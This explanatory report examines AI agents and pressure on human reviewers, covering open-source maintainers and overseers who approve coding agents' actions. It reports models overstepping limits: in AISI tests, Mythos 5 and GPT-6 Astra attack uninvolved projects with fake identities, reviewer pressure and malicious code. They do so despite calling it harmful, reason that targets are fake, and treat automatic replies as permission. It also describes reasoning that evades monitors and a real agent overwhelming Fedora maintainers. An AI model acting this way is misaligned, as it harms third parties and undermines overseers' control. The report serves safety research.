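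With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

"Carried on" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so these figures don't mean that every run ended with malware on a simulated GitHub. The runs also started when the model had already chosen its target and was about to submit the code, and continuing a plan may be easier than thinking of one. Even so, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the attack, because the model can correctly describe it as harmful when asked.

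Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they would say, if asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

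### What Mythos 5 concluded about its targets

In its reasoning during the original incident, Mythos 5 sometimes treated its targets as part of the exercise and sometimes as real. To study how it concluded that they were part of the exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and counted how often each appeared.

The most common reason, given in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent AISI had planted as bait, but many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 49% of its answers, it treated the developer's invitation to contribute as suspicious, although open-source projects invite contributions all the time. In 12%, it cited the date, which was correctly given as 2026, as if that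 proved the world was artificial.

Some of the arguments were circular. In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that a genuine exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. But the attack was Mythos 5's own idea, and the argument would be reasonable only if AISI had told it to attack the maintainer.

Every bad argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning shaped more by the desired conclusion than by the evidence. Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, and so favoured whatever beliefs allowed it to continue. They stress that their evidence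 for this is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training.

The one-sidedness is striking, but the method may exaggerate it. The researchers knew the maintainer was real when they compiled the list, and bad arguments are easier to overlook when their conclusion is true. Most of the counts also come from answers to direct questions rather than from the reasoning that preceded an attack. A preliminary look at Mythos 5's reasoning while it answered found similar mistakes.

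Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

This matters for anyone who reviews an agent's work by reading its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. An agent that has wrongly concluded its target is fake won't write down a plan to hurt anyone.

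### Do other models try the same thing?

To find out how common the behaviour was, AISI built a larger simulated test with 100 scenarios. Each began with a hacking challenge that the model had already failed to solve many times. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking an uninvolved project. The steps included investigating the developers, inventing an identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver malicious code.

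| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or rules |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or rules |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or rules |
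| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and again switched off the developers' filters, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models attack people in normal use. The comparison between models is more informative, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less inclined to attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 4.8 tried to influence a human reviewer in 11 of its 200 runs, but it ran out of space in 153, which may have hidden some attacks.

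Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. Constantin reports that they also began the attack far less often in Anthropic's own replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about the reason, with Anthropic apparently giving more credit to better training and AISI pointing to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

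AISI says it can't tell whether awareness of being tested explains the improvement in the newer Anthropic models. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The newer models raised this possibility much more often, and models that raise it generally don't attack, so their good behaviour could be partly a response to the test.

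The models' stated reasons for stopping offer some support for the explanation that training improved. The newer models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, while Mythos 5 mostly cited obstacles. But a model that suspects its ethics are being tested might well give the same reasons as the newer models. Both explanations could be true, and AISI's doubts seem justified until someone tests these models in situations they don't recognize as tests.

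### GPT-6 Astra and the automatic reply

By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had tested Astra before its release, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported slightly lower figures in September: 29% for Astra, 6% for Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The results in OpenAI's system card, its safety report on the model, came from an earlier version of AISI's test. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic because Astra had too often recognized it as artificial, so the September figures are probably more reliable.

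Astra used some methods on simulated reviewers that people have used on real ones. It sometimes submitted useful changes before a malicious one, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils, and returned with a new identity after a failure. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews, much as Mythos 5 had done to Demir.

Astra may have behaved worse because it believed that nobody was at risk. In the later round of testing, it wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, which was true. Souly and colleagues still consider its behaviour worrying. Astra often attacked while unsure whether the target was real, and in some runs after describing it as probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. It once decided that a string was fake because it counted 63 characters instead of 64, but the string did have 64. The attacks also broke the rules of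 the exercise, whether or not anyone could be harmed.

Unlike the other two OpenAI models, Astra often asked for permission. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked the operator at least once whether it could take a particular action in 82% of runs. No operator was present, and the software always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. It didn't have to pressure a reviewer in these runs, because the standard reply already sounded like approval.

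The original instructions listed which parts of the network were in scope, and the public internet wasn't among them. After the researchers added that anything not on the list was out of scope, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in four of 49 runs of those ten scenarios, down from 26 of 50.

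## Do AI agents make pressure campaigns cheap?

An attacker can use an AI agent to write endless complaints with almost no effort, but in the XZ Utils campaign the complaints were probably the smallest part of the work. Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens sent seven messages pressuring Lasse Collin, while Jia Tan sent over 500 patches to various projects.

The people running a campaign have to study the target, run the identities, write the messages, do useful work to earn trust, and wait. The table gives a rough idea of how long each of these took at XZ, assuming that Kumar and Ens were part of the operation. The hours are invented, since nobody outside the operation knows how long the work took.

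| Cost | What the XZ operation did | Invented hours of work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Presumably read the project's mailing list | 8 |
| Running identities | Kept up several names | 10 |
| Writing messages | Seven messages, at about 15 minutes each | 2 |
| Useful work | 500 patches, at three hours each | 1,500 |
| Waiting | Almost 28 months from the first patch to the backdoor | None, but a lot of time |

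On these figures, the messages took about 0.1% of the work. If each patch took only half an hour, the messages would still be under 1%. Jia Tan presumably wrote many of the patches after Collin had started to treat him as a co-maintainer, so earning Collin's trust took fewer than 500 patches. Even so, the operation would have saved almost no work if the messages had taken no effort.

### Studying the target

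AI agents make it cheap to research the targets of a pressure campaign. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a profile from public pages, starting with little more than a person's name and employer. Over 90% of the facts were correct, and a profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3. A pseudonym may not protect a reviewer much. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested agents on profiles stripped of names and links, and each attempt to identify the person cost between $1 and $4.

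The agent saves little on a single target, because a person can read a small project's mailing list in a day. Doing the same reading for 100 targets would take a person 20 working weeks and the agent about 17 hours and $300.

Researching a maintainer doesn't necessarily reveal what pressure will work on them. The Matplotlib agent researched Scott Shambaugh, but he didn't change his decision. Ens needed no research to find Collin's weak point, because Collin had just described it on the mailing list.

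### Running the identities

AI makes false identities easy to invent and maintain, but it can't give them a real history. The agent in the British test used several within about 34 hours. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), an agent kept one up for longer, posing as a human friend over WhatsApp for a week. It summarised each day's chat to draw on later, stayed offline overnight and added small typing mistakes.

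Keeping the writing of several invented people distinct is tedious, and humans make mistakes, as the similar errors in the XZ messages may show. An agent could give each identity its own style, but identities written by one model may still share habits that nobody thought to remove.

Criminals can buy identities for fake accounts, but a bought identity doesn't come with a record of contributions to the project, which is the main thing a new account lacks. Gressel and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in romance scams, where operators often set up social media profiles with identity documents bought for $70 to $100 each. Four sockpuppets at that price would cost at most $400, which is little for an operation that lasts years.

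### Writing the messages

AI makes messages almost free to produce, but the larger change is that an agent can answer every objection immediately and at length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and took under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An argument on a pull request used to take up both people's time, so the person asking might give up first, but an agent doesn't have that reason to stop.

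Something like this happened in May 2026 at Fedora, a version of Linux. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that an agent using a contributor's account reassigned bugs, posted useless replies, and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality assurance, wrote that the fix was wrong and the agent had answered objections with generated justifications until the maintainer was overwhelmed and merged it.

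This is the closest known case to an agent wearing down a reviewer. It's debatable whether it counts as pressure, since the agent gave reasons and wasn't hostile. One of Anaconda's developers called its replies slightly odd but plausible. But each reply needed an answer, and approval ended the work. Williamson found nothing clearly malicious, and LWN says the motive remains unknown.

### Doing useful work

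AI saves an attacker the most time in writing patches. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of Perl software reports using AI to produce 575 pull requests and 58 releases in that time, and reviewing every pull request. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), dozens of the security company's engineers worked with OpenAI's models and submitted 64 pull requests and 51 issues to 19 projects in one week. If AI cut the time for each of Jia Tan's patches from three hours to ten minutes, the 1,500 hours in the table would fall to about 83.

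An account called Kai Gritun better shows what an unknown agent could achieve than those cases, which involved experienced people working openly. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that this agent opened over 100 pull requests in two weeks without disclosing that it was an AI. Well-known projects such as Nx merged some of its code. The agent then emailed maintainers seeking paid work and cited the merged changes as proof of its competence.

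The agent got its code into 22 of the 95 projects it approached. This shows that an unknown agent can quickly build a record of accepted work, but accepting a small fix is a much smaller commitment than sharing control of a project. Jia Tan also took on chores such as preparing releases, and Collin had to see him do them reliably.

### Waiting

AI does little to shorten the wait. An agent could perhaps write 500 patches in a month, but someone would still have to review them, and such a burst would look strange. Apostol describes Kai Gritun's rapid activity as "reputation farming". Collin also wanted a co-maintainer with a lasting interest in the software, which takes time to demonstrate.

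AI agents make long campaigns cheaper to run. A person who spends two years on one project needs an income, while an agent can check in on many projects once a day. But Gressel and colleagues' agent ran for only a week, and the Matplotlib agent's long stretch of activity lasted 59 hours. Over two years, an agent would have far more chances to contradict itself or get banned.

AI may not be the cheapest way to hold long conversations. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to fully automating romance scams, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Those interviews took place in late 2024 and 2025, so the comparison may be out of date. It also applies less to an attack like XZ, since people who can improve compression software are harder to replace than people who copy messages from a script.

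### A hundred projects at once

Lower costs matter most to an attacker who doesn't care which project gives in. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of getting into each of 100 projects, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though the attacker would fail at 98 projects on average.

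| Chance of success per project | 10 projects | 100 projects | 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The 2% is invented, because too few failed attempts become public to estimate the real figure. The answer depends heavily on this number, as the table's middle column shows.

The attempts also wouldn't be independent, because maintainers talk to each other and GitHub can remove every account in a campaign at once. If someone exposed the campaign after ten projects and the rest refused, the chance of at least one success would be 18% instead of 87%.

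The projects could also share a weakness or a defence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that maintainers everywhere have learned to recognise the approach, so it never works, and a 50% chance that they haven't, so it works on 4% of projects. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls to 49%.

Getting into whichever project will let them in may not help an attacker much. The agent in the British test chose a very small project. A maintainer who works alone is probably easier to pressure, but many projects with only one maintainer have few users. An attacker who wants one particular project, as the people behind the XZ operation apparently did, gains nothing from getting into others.

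### How persuasive are AI agents?

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI's toughest human competitors were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

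The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

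In another experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, with the AI's effect down from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for code review than for politics, because a change stays merged even if the maintainer later stops finding the argument convincing.

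In contrast, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that covert persuasion did very little. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. In a separate group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved support by 21 points.

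The main problem was that the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Those who did see one still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. Some users also seem to have noticed the persuasion, since the targeted group on average rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

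The whole discussion on an agent's pull request is about its code, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. This makes the single open conversation the closer comparison.

Neither study measured a reviewer under pressure. Participants lost nothing by disagreeing, whereas a maintainer who refuses may face more messages or public criticism. The experiments on opinions tested whether AI can change what people believe, which affects p in the earlier rule, but not whether it can raise c, what a reviewer loses by refusing. The researchers also paid participants to take part in the conversations, while a maintainer can close the discussion. And a maintainer can test the code, which is a better check on a false claim than anything the participants had.

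Gressel and colleagues came closer to testing a long, friendly approach. Each of 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The sample was very small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. Still, the result suggests an agent can get people to do something by being pleasant, which is how the attacker got event-stream from Dominic Tarr.

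### Pressure that nobody intends

AI can strain reviewers even when nobody is running a campaign. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 2025 activity at 294 popular projects with a forecast based on trends from 2023 and 2024. The projects received about 27,000 more pull requests than forecast, an excess of 6.8%. The share of pull requests merged from people who contributed only once was 18% below the forecast.

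The increase looks smaller per project, averaging fewer than two extra pull requests a week. Almost all of it came from people who contributed more than once, which doesn't suggest a surge of strangers making one-off contributions. A forecast also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in 2025.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, or with a similar term. It found 1,786, all in 76 projects, with two projects accounting for over 40% of them. The monthly total rose from a handful in mid-2025 to over 300 in each of May, June and July 2026.

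Projects merged only 11 of these pull requests and closed 97.9% without merging them, half of those within about six hours. The author objected in only 4.1% of cases, for instance by asking the project to reconsider or by insulting the maintainers, so the Matplotlib agent's reaction looks unusual. But the study covers only contributions that maintainers recognised and marked, so it would miss an agent that passed for a competent person.

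Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who estimates that a popular project used to get two or three security reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and each can take two to eight hours to deal with. Even at two hours each, 100 reports would take one person five working weeks. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate, and described "a serious mental toll".

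This kind of volume probably makes maintainers refuse more often. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers gave no reason for marking or closing 439 of the pull requests, so refusing may have taken little more than a click. The greater danger is that many bad contributions leave a maintainer exhausted and grateful for a helpful stranger, as Tarr was. None of these studies measured whether overloaded projects grant access more readily.

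### What cheap messages can't buy

Messages may become less persuasive as they get easier to produce. Ten complaints used to be evidence that ten people cared enough to write, but they are weak evidence if one person can produce them all in a minute. Maintainers have already become suspicious. In 117 of Raskin and colleagues' cases, the only reason maintainers gave was that the contribution looked AI-generated.

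On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. That makes sense for an argument, which readers can judge on its merits. But an invented crowd of users stops working once the maintainer realises it is fake. Suspicion should therefore hurt sockpuppets more than agents that submit working code. Unfortunately, it also makes real users' complaints easier to dismiss.

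Account history is another obstacle. In Raskin and colleagues' study, maintainers closed or marked 82 pull requests because of the author's profile, for example when a new account had opened several in a short time. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 people who work on open-source software, 58% said they were likely to use signals such as account age to identify risky submissions.

But an attacker can create accounts now and use them in two years, or steal an old account to avoid the wait. The agent at Fedora may have used a stolen account. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the contributor who owned the account said someone had stolen his login details, though Williamson couldn't tell whether this was true.

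Maintainers can use AI too. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). A maintainer who can clear a backlog as quickly as the Perl maintainer did gives users less to complain about and needs less help from strangers. Kumar complained that Collin was slow, so faster releases might have removed both the excuse for the pressure and much of Jia Tan's appeal.

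AI help can also create more work for maintainers. Trail of Bits says that AI models are producing a "firehose" of security findings, and that overstretched maintainers have to separate the real flaws from the plausible false alarms. A maintainer who already doubts a change might benefit more from an AI that drafts replies than from one that checks code, since refusing repeated requests would then take almost as little effort as making them.

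## Can repeated requests wear down the people who approve an AI agent's actions?

Programmers who use a coding agent can get requests from it all day. Before the agent runs a command that might do damage, such as one that deletes a folder, it shows a permission prompt with the command for the programmer to approve or refuse. This makes the programmer an overseer. Overseers also review the code an agent writes, and some judge alerts about agents' behaviour, as AISI's security team did when it noticed data leaving a test machine.

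*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, advises teams to treat code review and the approval of actions as separate checks. A team can remove bad code before a release, but an approved command takes effect immediately. Approval prompts also interrupt other work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer who usually has three or four agent sessions open says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." He now leaves approvals for his coding to an automated check, but still checks the agent's work himself when it reviews pull requests for him.

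### Is an overseer in the same position as a maintainer?

| Condition | Volunteer maintainer | Overseer of a coding agent | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Issues and pull requests pile up around a day job | Prompts arrive throughout the working day | Yes |
| Working alone | Common on small projects | Usual at the prompt, though colleagues may review the code later | Mostly |
| Dependence on the requester's help | Strong for an exhausted maintainer, otherwise weak | Strong, because the agent is doing the overseer's own work | Yes |
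| Public exposure | Anyone can read a refusal | Normally only the overseer and perhaps the employer can see it | No |
| Pay and backing | Often neither | Usually a salary, and often a security team | No |
| Power to stop the requester | Can block an account, but the person may return under another name | Can end the session | Partly |

Workload is the clearest similarity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the prompts as requiring dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

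Overseers may depend on the requester even more than maintainers do. Lasse Collin wanted a co-maintainer, but XZ Utils could have carried on slowly without one. A programmer starts an agent because they want a task done, so each refusal holds up their own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that an agent's overseer should not benefit from approving its output, but a programmer who approves their own agent's commands nearly always does.

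Paid reviewers face time pressure too. Some of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had skipped reviews when short of time. But an employee can usually ask a colleague or a security team for a second opinion, which Collin mostly couldn't do.

An overseer can also stop the agent by closing the session, which most maintainers can't do, but refusing a single request often doesn't stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task after a refusal, so they may immediately send another prompt. This is often useful because the new request may be safer than the old one, but refusing still takes more effort than approving, as it did for the Fedora maintainer who had to answer an agent's every reply. Persistence is therefore the form of pressure most likely to affect an overseer's everyday work, while threats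 and guilt matter more when the decision concerns the AI system's own future.

### Fatigue, trust and pressure

Suppose a programmer approves a command that deletes the wrong folder. If they didn't read it because it was the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, the cause was approval fatigue. If they read it but assumed it was fine because the agent had been right all week, the cause was misplaced trust. If they thought it looked wrong and refused it twice, then approved it to make the agent stop asking, the cause was pressure.

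Under the earlier decision rule, misplaced trust and deception both lower the reviewer's estimate of the chance of harm, while a tired reviewer hardly makes an estimate. The approval looks the same in the agent's records whether the reviewer was too trusting, deceived or tired, which makes usage data hard to interpret.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. When the agent presents a whole plan instead, they reject 39% of the plans. Anthropic thinks the difference suggests that many people click through the prompts by reflex. The company published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

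A high approval rate can also come from careful reviewing. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful overseer refuses all 20, plus 10 harmless ones that look odd. A careless overseer also approves 97% of prompts, but refuses 30 at random and on average stops fewer than one of the dangerous ones. Plans may get more rejections simply because they contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

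A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

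These are poor results, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who always click quickly. The drop could also reflect fatigue or growing trust, but because the prompts were about different commands, it doesn't show what happens when an agent repeats a request that someone has refused.

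Some dangerous approvals happen because the prompt is unclear, not because the reviewer is tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, even a fully alert reviewer could easily approve a request to run a file called setup.py, because it looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is inside to run.

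In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Dominic Tarr did something similar when he ended the requests about his npm packages by giving the packages away. One decision like this is more useful to an attacker, or to an agent that has gone wrong, than any single approval.

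### What changes with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code. Pull requests also waited about three and a half times as long for a review. The study's interpretation is that growing workloads led people to approve by habit.

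Approval rates for people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone. The rise in approvals of agents' pull requests also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, which makes it less likely that better AI models explain it. But experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer instructions, or to use them for tasks they do well. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller, but size is a crude measure of how hard code is to review. Fewer comments could also mean fewer mistakes to comment on. A stronger test would count the bugs the reviewers missed.

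The evidence on permission prompts is more mixed. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how people's use of Claude Code changes over time. According to the research summary site jc-aiwiki, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used the agent at least 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupted when something seemed unusual.

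These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The text of the study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that some of them may also simply have changed a default setting they had never liked. It isn't clear whether watching catches as many problems as approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as hypotheses for other researchers to test, that developers who watch an agent's output may read its requests less closely and that everyone may read them less closely as a session goes on.

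The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Self-reports can be wrong, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

### The Uber breach

The best-known case of repeated requests ending in approval is a human attacker's break-in at Uber in September 2022. The attacker had a contractor's password, probably bought from criminals, but Uber also required the contractor to approve each login. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the contractor received a request each time the attacker tried to log in, and eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and downloaded internal messages. Uber attributed the attack to someone linked to the hacking group Lapsus$.

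Unlike the prompts in Anthropic's experiment, these were all for the same approval, which the contractor had already refused. But repetition may not have been the only cause. Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* reports that the hacker claimed to have messaged the target on WhatsApp, posing as an Uber IT worker who needed the login approved. By this account, the target gave in after about an hour of pestering. Uber's statement doesn't mention any WhatsApp messages. If the hacker's story is true, the target had a false reason to approve the login as well as a strong wish for the prompts to stop.

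The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US government panel that investigated Lapsus$ and related groups, found that attackers sent employees repeated login prompts, sometimes late at night, until someone approved one. The attackers also posed as help desk staff to encourage approval in only a few cases, so they apparently often relied on the prompts alone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that annoyed users may press accept by accident or to make the prompts stop.

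Repeated requests can succeed without making the user less careful. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports Microsoft's finding that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every user had an independent 1% chance of accepting each prompt, the chance of at least one approval in 100 prompts would be about 63%, even if the user was just as careful at the hundredth prompt as at the first. But the 1% might instead be a small group who approve everything, in which case repeating the request to anyone else would achieve nothing. The truth is probably in between. An AI agent that asks again after a refusal similarly gets another chance at a careless moment, whether or not it wears the reviewer down.

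Refusing should also have been easier for the contractor than for an overseer, because the contractor had nothing to gain from a login they hadn't started, whereas a programmer wants the agent to finish. But a programmer can switch off the agent, and the contractor had no equally simple way to stop the person sending the prompts.

### Doctors and drug-safety alerts

Medicine has a longer record of people dealing with repeated warnings. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. An overseer who dismisses an alert about an agent and lets it continue makes a similar choice.

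Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined earlier studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) estimated 90%, based on 16 articles.

Many of the overrides are correct, though, because the doctor often has information about the patient that the software lacks. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies in which experts checked the decisions, and the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. That range is so wide that readers can learn almost nothing from the override rate about how carefully doctors read the alerts.

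Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York. Besides drug alerts, they studied over 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient.

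But clinicians with more patients or more visits did not accept fewer reminders, just as the Swedish study of nurses found no sign that long shifts changed their decisions. Acceptance also did not generally decline in the months after a new reminder appeared. Of the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow, only one, for seasonal flu vaccines, showed an early peak and then a drop. Being asked too many uninformative questions seems to matter more than being busy. However, the Ancker study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may also have conditions that make the reminders less useful.

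Repeating a drug alert almost never changed clinicians' minds. After overriding one, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. The figure for reminders was 87.9%.

The clinical evidence suggests that people deal with repeated messages in whatever way gets them back to work fastest. Overriding an alert lets a doctor carry on with the prescription, but refusing an agent interrupts the overseer's work, so the fastest response to a permission prompt is usually to approve it. Doctors' willingness to override alerts is therefore no reassurance that overseers will refuse an agent's repeated requests.

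### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Providers can build some oversight measures into the system, and the organisation using it can put others in place.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for problems, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces.

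When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in areas such as policing and border control. The two-person requirement is the only part of Article 14 that directly addresses an overseer working alone.

Automation bias is close to misplaced trust. Article 14 doesn't mention fatigue, limit how many decisions a person may face in a day, or set rules for requests that a system repeats after a refusal. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that sends hundreds of prompts a day, but that would be an interpretation. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Telling programmers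 about automation bias is unlikely to help much if they still have to answer 200 prompts a day.

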